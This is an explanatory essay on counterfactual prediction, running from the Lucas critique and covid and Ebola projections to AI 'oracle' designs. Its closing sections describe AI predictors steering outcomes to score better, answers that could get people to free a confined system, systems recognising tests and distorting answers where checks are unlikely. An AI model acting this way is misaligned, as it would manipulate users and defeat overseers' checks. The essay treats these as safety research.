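In the bottom row, the rate increase is half the rise in inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. People also learn about both increases at the start, as they would if they knew the rule. An older method would have used a new surprise shock each year, which is unrealistic if the aim is to predict what happens under a rule that everyone understands.

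The Lucas critique doesn't apply to the method's results if two main assumptions hold. The first is that the economy responds in proportion, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. This becomes doubtful for a large change such as abandoning an inflation target. The second is that the rule for setting interest rates affects people's behavior only through current and expected rates. This fails in Lucas's own example of sellers who can't tell a rise in demand from general inflation, because the rule also changes how they interpret prices.

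Researchers also need to observe news about interest rates at many future dates, but they have reliable estimates for only a few. Later work by Tomás Caravello, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf fills the gaps with structural models that fit the shocks economists can measure. This makes the method more widely usable, but it brings back some of the assumptions about behaviour that the original method was meant to avoid.

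In *Identification of Systematic Monetary Policy* (2023), Lukas Hack, Klodiana Istrefi and Matthias Meier study a rare case in which the policy rule itself varies. Voting rights on the Federal Reserve's policy committee rotate each year among the heads of its regional banks, so the committee becomes stricter or more lenient about inflation for reasons unrelated to the economy. The study uses this rotation much as researchers use the assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. It found that extra government spending raised output much more when the committee was lenient. But everyone knows that the votes will rotate again, so the results may not apply to a permanent change in the rule.

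### How much does the critique matter in practice?

If Lucas was right, relationships estimated from past data should shift when a central bank changes its behaviour. The Federal Reserve's behaviour changed considerably in the late twentieth century, yet statistical tests often found no such shift. Glenn Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005) suggests that the shift may have been too small for the tests to detect easily. In plausible models in which people look ahead, policy changes of the size that occurred would have altered the estimated relationships only slightly.

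A shift in economic relationships that is too small to detect will often be too small to make ordinary forecasts much worse. But failing to detect a shift doesn't prove that the relationships stayed fixed. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Jesper Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique was true and important, and found that a standard test usually missed it in samples as short as the ones economists have.

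In *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) found that some models in which people look ahead were less stable than models that relied only on past data and fitted the data better. Forward-looking models are supposed to be the more reliable kind when policy changes. A model can fail after a policy change because it ignores people's expectations or because it describes them wrongly.

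Recent British inflation suggests that behaviour can change enough to affect a forecast. For its November 2026 projection, the Bank of England estimated how energy prices feed into wages using a period when households were paying close attention to inflation. It expects these knock-on effects to add about half a percentage point to inflation in the second half of the forecast period. Estimates from the calmer years before 2020 would probably have been smaller. The change came from people's experience of high inflation rather than a new policy rule, but a forecaster who assumed that behaviour was fixed would make the same kind of error.

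### Can a published forecast still be right?

People react to forecasts as well as to policies. Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it.

Suppose a government agency forecasts the price of wheat, and farmers plant more when the forecast is high. A bigger harvest lowers the price, so that

actual price = 150 − 0.5 × price that farmers expect

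If the agency publishes nothing, farmers expect last year's price of 120, and the actual price is 90, which the agency can work out in private. But if it publishes 90, farmers plant less and the price is 105. If it publishes 105, the price is 97.5. A published forecast is correct only if it is 100.

Their proof assumes that the price has a minimum and a maximum. If the agency forecasts the minimum, the actual price can't be lower than the forecast, and if it forecasts the maximum, the actual price can't be higher. If the actual price responds to the forecast without jumps, then some forecast in this range must equal the price that results from it.

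To find that forecast, the agency must know how farmers will respond. It would have to estimate this from how they responded to past forecasts, but their trust in the agency may have changed since then. A central bank that publishes a forecast of its own interest rates faces the same problem, because the forecast affects borrowing, wages and prices as soon as people read it.

There may also be more than one correct forecast. If a respected forecaster says a bank is sound, depositors leave their money there and it survives, but if the forecaster says it will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The forecaster therefore can't choose between the two predictions on accuracy alone.

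The correct published forecast also does not show what the price would have been without a forecast. That price, 90 in the wheat example, is the equivalent of a model-unseen risk. The agency could calculate it and publish it, clearly labelled as the price if farmers had seen no forecast. But the price farmers actually receive would then depend on how they interpreted the label.

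## Can a projection of an epidemic without measures ever be checked?

An unmitigated projection estimates a whole country's untreated risk, meaning how many people would fall ill or die if an epidemic spread and nobody tried to stop it. Governments nearly always act against a dangerous epidemic, so the projected outcome almost never happens, and researchers can check only parts of the reasoning behind the projection.

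### From a reproduction number to a death toll

The simplest projection needs two numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, is how many people one infected person infects, on average, when everyone is susceptible and behaves normally. The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die.

Suppose R0 is 2.4 and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Write z for the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Each of these people exposes 2.4 others, so the average person faces 2.4 × z exposures over the whole epidemic. If exposures happen at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−2.4z). The people who escape make up 1 − z of the population, which gives the final-size equation:

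z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

Trying 0.80 for z on the right-hand side gives 0.85. Putting 0.85 back in gives 0.87, and the answer soon settles at 0.88, so 88% of people catch the disease. New infections start to decline once 58% have had it (1 − 1/2.4), because each case then infects fewer than one other person. But so many people are infectious by then that the total keeps rising well past 58%.

More detailed models give a lower figure because people don't mix at random. An infectious person spends much of the day with family and colleagues who may already have had the disease, and people with few contacts often escape it. If half the population has twice as many contacts as the other half and R0 is still 2.4, the disease infects 91% of the half with more contacts and 70% of the rest, or 81% overall.

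### Imperial College's Report 9

In *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues simulated covid-19 spreading through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community in Great Britain and the United States. With an R0 of 2.4 and no response of any kind, 81% of the simulated population caught the virus. With a fatality rate of 0.9%, the simulation gave 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Taking 0.9% of 81% of Britain's 65 million people gives about 475,000, so most of the result comes from those two percentages.

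The fatality rate was a bigger source of uncertainty than R0. An R0 of 2.0 lowered the projected British toll to 410,000, and an R0 of 2.6 raised it to 550,000. The researchers' range for the fatality rate, 0.4% to 1.4%, would by itself put the toll anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) used a separate model and projected 350,000 UK deaths without measures.

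Ferguson and colleagues called their no-action scenario unlikely, because people would probably change their behaviour even if the government did nothing. They used it as a baseline for comparing policies:

| Response in Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s for a few months | About 250,000 |
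| Isolation and quarantine, plus distancing for everyone and school closures whenever intensive care cases rise | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The British government advised people to distance themselves on the day the report came out, and ordered a lockdown a week later. England had 45,130 deaths by 1 June, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Some critics treated the projected 510,000 deaths as a forecast that had been very wrong, while some defenders of the lockdown credited it with saving as many lives as the difference between the two figures.

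Neither conclusion follows, because the actual toll is the outcome under the response that took place. The recorded deaths are equally consistent with a response that prevented the great majority of 510,000 deaths and with one that prevented far fewer, out of 150,000. A toll well above 510,000 would have been strong evidence against the projection, since the measures were very unlikely to have increased deaths from the virus, but a lower toll was likely whether the projection was right or wrong.

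### The Ebola projection of 2014

In August 2014, as Ebola spread quickly in West Africa, leaders of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked their modeller Martin Meltzer how bad the epidemic could get if nothing was done, according to the Press Herald. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if trends continued. Allowing for unreported cases raised the figure to 1.4 million.

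West Africa had about 21,000 reported cases by the time critics looked back at the projection. Risk and Resilience Hub describes the projection as more than 65 times too high, but that figure compares a projected 1.4 million cases, including unreported ones, with reported cases only. The projection for reported cases alone was about 26 times too high.

Even so, the gap is very large, and compound growth could explain it. CDC estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 112 days from the end of September to 20 January, cases would multiply by 49 if they doubled every 20 days, and by 177 if they doubled every 15. CDC's researchers warned that people might change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, and suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate.

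They had checked the model over a much shorter period. Using data up to late August, it overestimated Liberia's cases on 9 September by 8.8% and underestimated Sierra Leone's on 13 September by 7.6%. These errors were small, but the check shows only that growth continued for another two weeks.

The same paper projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December. Foreign governments then sent money and staff, and communities changed their behaviour. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that the agency's earlier figures had assumed nothing would be done. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues) cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. Each prevented case would also have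 led to others later. But that estimate comes from a model too, so it can't independently confirm the projection.

Other forecasters, like CDC, projected too many cases. Chretien's *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no further response were higher than the number of cases later reported. The error grew by 29% with each extra week of the forecast. Models built to slow the projected growth of cases had 90% less error.

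That is a good reason to slow the growth when forecasting what will happen. But it doesn't show that the slowed models better estimated an epidemic without a response, because the slowdown may have captured the effect of the response that the scenario excluded. In the example of the thousand patients, the model that ignored treatment also scored better on the recorded outcomes, although it was wrong about the untreated risk.

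### Would people have carried on as normal?

"No intervention" can mean that the government does nothing, or that nobody changes their behaviour at all. Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths assumes the second. But in a frightening epidemic, many people will stay at home without being ordered to. A model that keeps contacts at their normal level as deaths rise therefore has the kind of flaw that Lucas found in economic models.

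A small change to the simple model shows how much this matters. Let S be the share of people who haven't yet had the virus, and i the share who catch it in one 6.5-day "generation", the average time from one infection to the next in Report 9. Suppose people reduce their contacts as infections rise, so that each case infects

R = 2.4 × S / (1 + i/c)

other people. Here c is the level of infection at which people halve their contacts. If c is 1%, they halve them when 1% of the population catches the virus in a generation, and reduce them further if infections go higher. For a country of 65 million with a fatality rate of 0.9%, the results are roughly:

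| Voluntary response | Infected a year after infections level off | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% (the epidemic is over) | 515,000 |
| Contacts halve at 1% per generation | 43% | 250,000 |
| Contacts halve at 0.25% per generation | 17% | 100,000 |

All of these rows assume that the government takes no measures. In the last two, people relax as infections fall, so the epidemic continues slowly and would eventually infect about 58% of the population if no vaccine arrived. Voluntary caution therefore prevents some deaths and postpones many others, so the projected number of deaths depends on how far ahead we look.

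A government deciding whether to order a lockdown needs a projected toll that accounts for the precautions people would take on their own. Using the first row would exaggerate the lockdown's benefit. But c is very hard to know in advance because nobody can measure it in normal times. It may also depend on what officials say, on news from abroad and on the projection itself.

*World models for epidemiology* criticises much scenario research for assuming that people's behaviour stays fixed. The *SL-BiLEM* model (2026) includes people's responses. In its three test scenarios, having no policy raised total cases by 102% to 282%, but changing the assumed transmission rate by 20% could change the estimated effects by as much as 114%. The ranking of policies stayed the same, which suggests that such a model is more trustworthy for choosing between policies than for estimating how many people would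 fall ill without any.

### How many deaths did the measures prevent?

The best-known estimate for the first wave of covid-19 comes from another Imperial College study. Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that measures in 11 European countries had prevented 3.1 million deaths by early May 2020, and that lockdowns had reduced transmission by 81%. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the study in court as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

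Flaxman and colleagues worked backwards from recorded deaths to estimate how the reproduction number had changed in each country. They then calculated how many people would have died if it had stayed at its starting value, so "no intervention" again means no change in behaviour. Their model let the reproduction number change only on the dates when governments introduced measures, so its estimates of the measures' effects included the effect of any caution people adopted on their own.

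Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, object that the reproduction number also falls as people change their behavior voluntarily and become immune. The point about voluntary changes seems stronger, because Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of people in these countries had caught the virus by early May, too few for immunity to have slowed the spread much.

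Soltesz and colleagues (2020) argued that the model was too flexible to show which measures had worked. Transmission also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown. The model accounted for this by giving Sweden's ban on public events a large effect, although the same kind of ban had almost no effect elsewhere.

Chin and colleagues (2021) fitted different Imperial College models to European data and got conflicting results. Lockdown was the most effective measure in the model that Flaxman and colleagues had used, but it had little or no benefit in a model based on people's movements, because movement and transmission had usually fallen before lockdown began. However, lockdowns work partly by reducing movement, so a model that already accounts for movement can underestimate their effect, much as adjusting for lung disease can hide the harm of smoking.

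More data of the same kind wouldn't have resolved the dispute. In *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, Mader and Rüttenauer (2022) point out that countries introduced their measures at similar times in the first wave, which makes their effects hard to separate. No comparable country went without measures, so positivity fails for the unmitigated scenario.

Sweden is the usual stand-in for a country without measures. It had fewer than 6,000 deaths in the first wave among about 10 million people, or less than 0.06% of the population, compared with almost 0.8% in Report 9's scenario for Britain without measures. This is good evidence that a country could avoid a lockdown without having nearly as many deaths as in that scenario. But Sweden banned large gatherings, moved older students to remote teaching and asked people to keep their distance, so its death toll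 is poor evidence of how many people would have died without any measures.

Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) compared Sweden with an average of other European countries, weighted to match Sweden's epidemic before the lockdowns. They estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish deaths by 38%. They also found that Swedes had cut their movements considerably without one. The 38% is therefore an estimate of the extra effect of a lockdown on people who were already being careful, and isn't directly comparable with the 3.1 million.

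### What if Britain had locked down a week earlier?

A less ambitious question is what would have happened if the same measures had come sooner. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in 2025, says that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. The full report's executive summary puts the reduction at 48% and says that modelling "established" it.

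GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry was presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. The statistics regulator also questioned the Inquiry's wording. The Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report had said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved those lives.

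The wording matters because another model gives a very different number. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* puts the reduction at 34,385 deaths by 1 June, or 74% of its modelled total.

Such a difference may come from different estimates of how fast infections were growing just before the lockdown. Suppose infections double at a steady rate until the lockdown, then decline at a rate that doesn't depend on when it starts. Locking down a week earlier then removes one week of growth from the entire wave. If infections were doubling every 3.6 days, the wave would be 74% smaller. If they were doubling every 7.4 days, it would be 48% smaller. The result therefore depends heavily on how far people had already slowed the virus in the week before 23 March, when the government was advising them to stay apart but not yet ordering it. Both studies used more elaborate models, but their estimates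 also depend on this.

The calculation also assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown just as well on 16 March, when fewer had died. Still, modelling known measures a week earlier requires much less guesswork than modelling no measures at all. An earlier lockdown would probably have saved many lives in the first wave, though the figure of 23,000 is only an estimate.

### Checking the parts

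Researchers can test many parts of a projection. Blood tests show how many people have had a virus, which helps establish its fatality rate, and surveys can measure how many contacts people have. Other programmers can check the code. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*, released files that reproduce Report 9's tables, and these received an independent certificate. This makes a coding error less likely, but it doesn't show that the assumptions were right.

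A model can also be tested on the policies that governments actually adopted. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a model in which language models simulate how people respond to an epidemic. Its developers couldn't observe the alternative policies they wanted to study, so they gave the model the actual policies from autumn 2020, hid the later hospital admissions, and compared its four-week projections from 13 starting dates with what happened.

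The largest exercise of this kind is the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from several teams. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed 14 rounds of projections published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, typically the four combinations of a high or low value for two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread.

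A projection can miss because its model is bad or because its scenario didn't come true. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. They could do this for 19 of the 28 factors, and the true value lay between the high and low assumptions for 14 of them. Unanticipated new variants disrupted half of the projection rounds, on average 22 weeks in. The researchers discarded the weeks after such a variant took over and kept only the scenarios closest to reality. They scored the projections on the remaining 31% of the original material.

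| Combined projection, where assumptions roughly held | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% intervals | 78% to 80% |
| The same for a typical single model | 40% to 42% |
| Error compared with assuming no change from current levels | 39% to 58% lower |
| Error compared with forecasts made only four weeks ahead | 41% to 104% higher |
| Correctly predicted a rise, fall or flat trend | 43% (33% by guessing) |

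These results are respectable for projections that ran months ahead, although the intervals were too narrow and the projections predicted growth in only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing. The four-week forecasts also had the advantage of more recent data.

If the models were sound, projections for the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best. They did in only 57% of comparisons, so some projections were accurate for the wrong reasons. As another check, the researchers suggest rerunning old projections with corrected assumptions, as the Bank of England does with its inflation forecasts.

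None of this tests a projection of an epidemic without measures. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to evaluate the scenarios about distancing and similar measures. Even with those data, they could have scored a scenario in which people dropped all precautions only if people had actually dropped them. A model that performs well under the measures in place deserves more trust than one that doesn't, but its prediction for a world without those measures is still an extrapolation.

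### Simulated epidemics with known answers

Researchers can observe an epidemic both with and without measures if they simulate it. *Reservoir* (Dudlev and Magdaleno, 2026) offers 500,000 simulated outbreaks in which the true effect of each intervention is known. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Prediction in Epidemic Time Series with Time-Varying Interventions* (Mu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations matched more closely to real data, from 158 American counties. The researchers created an artificial population for each county, adjusted the simulation until it reproduced the recorded covid-19 cases from October 2020 to April 2021, and then reran it with the workplace or school policies reversed.

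They used the results to score several methods on two tasks, predicting the number of cases and predicting how much a policy changed it. Here are four of the methods in the test where only workplace policy varied (lower is better):

| Method | Error in cases | Error in the policy's effect |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner (one network, with policy as an input) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 0.82 | 0.59 |
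| T-learner (separate networks for each policy) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| TE-CDE (designed for effects over time) | 1.95 | 0.56 |

Of these four methods, the S-learner had the smallest error in cases but the largest error in the policy's effect. The method that estimated the effect best had by far the largest error in cases. Mu and colleagues attribute the S-learner's poor estimate of the effect mainly to large errors in a few counties and periods. This pattern didn't always hold, since the S-learner was nearly the best at estimating effects when school and workplace policies both varied. But the results show that an accurate case forecast doesn't guarantee a good estimate of what a policy did.

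The benchmark's "true" answers depend on its simulator. When Mu and colleagues reversed a policy in the simulation, they kept the transmission rates they had fitted to the real epidemic. If people had become more careful because cases were rising, those rates still reflected that caution even when the reversed policy changed the number of cases. They also dropped counties where the simulation couldn't reproduce the recorded epidemic. Places with several irregular waves were the hardest to fit, and changes in behaviour may well have caused some of those waves.

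## What does this experience teach about AI predictors meant to ignore their own influence?

Some AI safety researchers want to build very capable systems, often called oracles, that only answer questions. An oracle still affects the world because people act on its answers, and the researchers want to make sure that it doesn't choose its answers for the sake of those effects. They therefore ask what would happen if nobody read an answer. A hospital must ask the same question about a risk score when it wants to measure the score's effect.

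### How could a predictor gain accuracy by steering events?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, a predictor announces the chance that the number will go up. The announcement sets the odds, so any figure from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance once announced.

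Every announcement in that range is perfectly calibrated, but some score better than others. Announcing 50% each time gives an average Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 75% gives a better score, 0.19, because the announcement has made the steps easier to predict. Training that rewards accuracy would therefore favour announcing 75%, even though this pushes the number steadily upwards. A predictor could also announce 75% whenever the number is below some target and 25% whenever it is above. That would bring the number to the target and keep it nearby, with the same score of 0.19.

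In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable. Even without such a strategy, several different predictions might each come true if announced, so the system would in effect choose the outcome by choosing which prediction to announce.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

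Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume more pessimistically that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the system from its confinement, and that the system would get its highest reward that way. Their "counterfactual oracle" is meant to be safe even then.

For a small random share of questions, nobody sees the answer. An automated judge waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. For all the other questions, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it produced. The reward is

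R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here E is the event that the answer stays hidden, and I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. The squared error with a minus sign in front is one such rule. The best answer is then

o = E[F | E]

or the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this should work. What happens after people read an answer has no effect on the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence it.

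In the moving-number example, suppose up and down are equally likely when nobody sees the announcement. On the hidden steps, announcing 50% still scores 0.25, but announcing 75% now scores 0.31, so steering makes the score worse.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling: a company then earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. For a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, it learned to predict 6, but the company earned 7.8 when that forecast was published, so the error on published forecasts never disappeared. The network learned the intended quantity, but this is weak evidence about safety, since a network this simple could not have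 manipulated anyone.

### Which risk would the oracle report?

The oracle's target is the model-unseen risk. For the thousand patients this is 16.5%, not the untreated risk of 25%, because doctors who don't see the answer still treat many of them. Similarly, if a good oracle had been asked in early 2020 how many people in Britain would die of covid-19, its answer would have allowed for any lockdown the government was going to order anyway. If ministers had taken that answer as the death toll without any measures and dropped their plans, they would have repeated the mistake of sending the asthma patients home.

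It makes sense for a warning to predict the risk that would exist if nobody saw the model's prediction. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask an oracle about future dangers hope its predictions will prove false because someone acts on them.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a prediction of what would happen without the prediction no longer applies once someone has read it. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. The chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, but if it announces 40%, she and her investors react and the chance falls to about 31%. Announcing either 10% or 90% would make that number correct, but the oracle's choice between them would then determine the company's future. Heitzig instead proposes a fixed rule that produces a range, which here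 is 10% to 40% if people react to the middle of the range.

The objection is right if the founder wants to know what will happen. It is weaker if she wants to know what will happen unless she changes something, which is closer to what a doctor asks. Heitzig's rule also requires an estimate of how people would react to every range the oracle might announce. We only observe an outcome for the range it does announce, so this is another selective labels problem.

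### Do the clinical assumptions hold?

Hiding answers at random ensures exchangeability, because which answers people read depends only on chance. It also ensures positivity if every question has some chance of having its answer hidden. A hospital's holdout set works for the same reasons.

Using a coin toss to decide whether to hide an answer doesn't guarantee consistency. Hiding an answer must change nothing except that people don't know it, and this can fail in several ways. A user who gets no answer may ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid because the first answer would then predict what happens in a world where people read the second. Users may also delay a decision because an answer is missing, which they wouldn't do if they had never had an oracle. And some questions require people to act even when they have no answer. For example, the answer to "Will this medical treatment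 work?" can be scored only if somebody tests the treatment anyway.

Interference, where published answers affect the outcomes of hidden ones, is harder to prevent. If the system hides 1% of its answers, people still read the other 99%. It may hide its forecast for one company, but investors will still use its forecasts for that company's rivals. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design lets the system hide several answers together, so it could hide the forecasts for a whole industry at once. But outcomes in one industry tend to move together, so 100 related answers provide less information than 100 unrelated ones.

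### What can 100 hidden answers show?

Suppose people ask 10,000 questions and the system hides 1% of the answers, which leaves 100 outcomes to score. If the event happens 25% of the time, the standard error of its estimated rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. Halving that error requires hiding four times as many answers from people who asked for them.

| Share of answers hidden | Outcomes to score | Standard error for a 25% event | Chance of seeing no cases of a 1-in-1,000 event |
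|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.3 points | 90% |
| 4% | 400 | 2.2 points | 67% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 37% |

The last column shows the difficulty with rare events. If none of the events in the 100 hidden answers happens, their true frequency could still be as high as 3%. That result would be consistent with an oracle's estimate of either one in a thousand or one in fifty.

Hiding the answer to a grave question can do harm. Few people would accept a 1% chance of losing a correct warning about a pandemic, so most would probably exempt such questions from hiding. Positivity would then fail, as it does for patients whom doctors always treat. For a counterfactual oracle, this could be worse than a shortage of test data. If the oracle can recognise an exempt question, it has no incentive to answer truthfully, because its reward is zero whatever it answers.

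A one-off question, such as whether two particular countries will go to war this year, has only one outcome, and people either read the oracle's answer beforehand or didn't. That outcome can't show whether a probability of, say, 25% was right. Researchers can pool many such questions, but that shows only how well the oracle does on average across a mixed collection.

If a system maximises its expected reward, its best answer is the same whether the design hides 1% of its answers or half of them. The incentive therefore doesn't depend on precise measurement, but somebody still has to find out whether training has produced such a system. Learning is also slow at a 1% rate, because it takes 50,000 questions to produce 500 scored examples.

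### Asking about a deleted answer without deleting it

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this problem by erasing answers only in the model that the system uses to work them out. Real users always get to read the answers, so there are no outcomes from cases where the answers were hidden to compare them with.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as high intelligence with little goal-directedness and few means of acting. Users could ask such a system how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer will be deleted immediately.

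The assumption that an answer was deleted must not contradict what the system knows. A conditional probability is the chance that the assumption and the event both hold, divided by the chance that the assumption holds. If the data rule out a deleted answer, the divisor is zero, so the probability is undefined and no prediction is more correct than any other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which is a version of the positivity problem. Actually deleting a few answers would reduce it, because the data would then contain examples of deleted answers.

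Their 2026 paper takes a different approach. It treats a released answer as an intervention, so that the predictor estimates

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

or the chance of y, given the facts x, if the system releases the answer q. Releasing no prediction is also an option. Separate software, which people can audit, decides what to release. This predictor doesn't ignore its influence. It is supposed to forecast that influence accurately while having no stake in the result, because its training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what its answers bring about.

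This gives users more choice than a counterfactual oracle does. They could ask about a world where nobody sees the answer, or one where the government takes no measures. But a hospital that hides scores at random observes some of the outcomes it wants to predict, while the Scientist AI would have to infer them from other data.

### What would ordinary logs teach a predictor?

An AI predictor trained on outcomes that occurred after people had read its answers would learn what happens when people read them, just as the pneumonia model learned how asthma patients fared with intensive care.

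Suppose, for example, that the developers publish a forecast of 6 for one of the 26 companies and retrain the network on the result. The company earns 7.8, so the second forecast is 7.8. That raises its profit to 8.9, which becomes the third forecast, and the process eventually settles at 10.5. The forecast is then exactly right, but it is 75% higher than what the company would have earned without one. This happens even though the network has no goals and nobody designed it to manipulate profits.

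The 2026 proposal partly guards against this because the predictor never trains on the results of its own answers. But its developers may add those results to the training data for a later version, which would then have to separate the effect of the earlier answers from everything else that determined the outcome.

None of this matters when a prediction doesn't affect the outcome. For example, astronomers can train a model on past eclipses without accounting for who read the forecasts.

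### Does accuracy show that a predictor has no influence?

A predictor's answers can score well after people have read them and still have affected the outcome. The predictor that steers the moving number, for example, is perfectly calibrated at every step. van Amsterdam and colleagues found that, under their assumptions, a clinical model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's risk. Applying that result requires measuring calibration at both times, and answers that people have read provide only the measurement after deployment.

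Hiding some answers can help show whether the answers affect outcomes. If the event follows 25% of hidden answers and 40% of similar answers that people read, the answers are probably having an effect. But with 100 answers hidden and 9,900 read, the answers would have to change the event's probability by about 12 percentage points on average to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In simulations by Gower-Winter and Krempl, even 10,000 cases in each group were too few to detect very small effects reliably.

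Bengio and colleagues (2026) formally require that training be indifferent to the consequences of the predictor's answers. They concede that this is difficult to test from the system's behaviour alone. Researchers would also have to examine how its developers trained it.

### Who saw the answer, and what did they do?

When people have acted on predictions, researchers can adjust for the effects only if they know who saw each prediction, what that person did and what else guided the decision. This is already hard in hospitals, and the developers of one model may not know that another model's predictions have affected their data.

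A general-purpose predictor would usually have worse records than a hospital. Its operator can log the question, the answer and the user's account, but the log won't show whether the user repeated the answer in a meeting or a newspaper printed it. Adjusting for the predictor's influence is more realistic when one answer leads to one recorded decision, as when a bank uses a prediction to approve or refuse a loan. Even then, as in hospitals, a complete log doesn't help if the bank always follows the prediction.

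### Can data reveal a world without the predictor?

If almost everyone comes to rely on an AI predictor, no one will be able to observe a society without it. Hiding an answer shows what happens when that answer is missing but people still see many others. Estimating what would happen if people had no answers at all requires a model of how they would behave.

Epidemic projections can depend heavily on that model. In the simple example of an epidemic without government measures, strong voluntary caution cut deaths over the first year or so by about four-fifths, and nobody could have measured that caution beforehand.

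The 2026 paper handles unfamiliar situations by requiring every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. This is reasonable for physics but less secure for people's reactions to a new and unusually trusted predictor because, as Lucas objected, people behave differently when their expectations change. The constant mechanism may be how people learn whom to trust, but the predictor would have to infer it from data on less capable forecasters.

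Bengio and colleagues reply that a good predictor would be uncertain in such cases, and that the system can withhold an answer when the uncertainty is large. They also accept that their proofs don't settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise a particular danger. Extrapolation is safer when new cases resemble past ones. For example, investors' reactions to last year's forecasts are probably a good guide to how they will react to a slightly better one.

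### Where does the comparison with medicine break down?

A clinical risk score is a fixed formula, so it gives the same result whether or not a doctor will look at it. A capable AI system might detect whether anyone will see its prediction. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. LawZero, where Bengio's group works, has discussed how a system might recognise training from the kind of noise developers add, whatever the data are about. Developers often switch off random parts of a network during training, a technique called dropout, and some add a different kind of noise when the system is in use.

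If a predictor can detect which answers people will read, its hidden answers are no longer a fair sample. Designers can prevent this by recording each answer before randomly deciding whether to show it. This works only if every question has the same chance of having its answer shown, because exempting serious questions would help the predictor guess which answers people will read.

One answer may also affect millions of people. A hospital can hide some patients' scores and compare those patients with the rest, but a public forecast that a large bank will fail affects the whole economy. There may be no unaffected group to compare, as there is none when a central bank sets its interest rate.

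The most important difference is that clinical models don't choose outputs for their effects. Researchers who knew how hospitals treated asthma could work out where the pneumonia model would go wrong. A predictor with goals of its own might make errors that served those goals in places testers were unlikely to check. If it distorted one answer in a thousand, a random sample of 100 answers would have about a 90% chance of containing no distorted ones.

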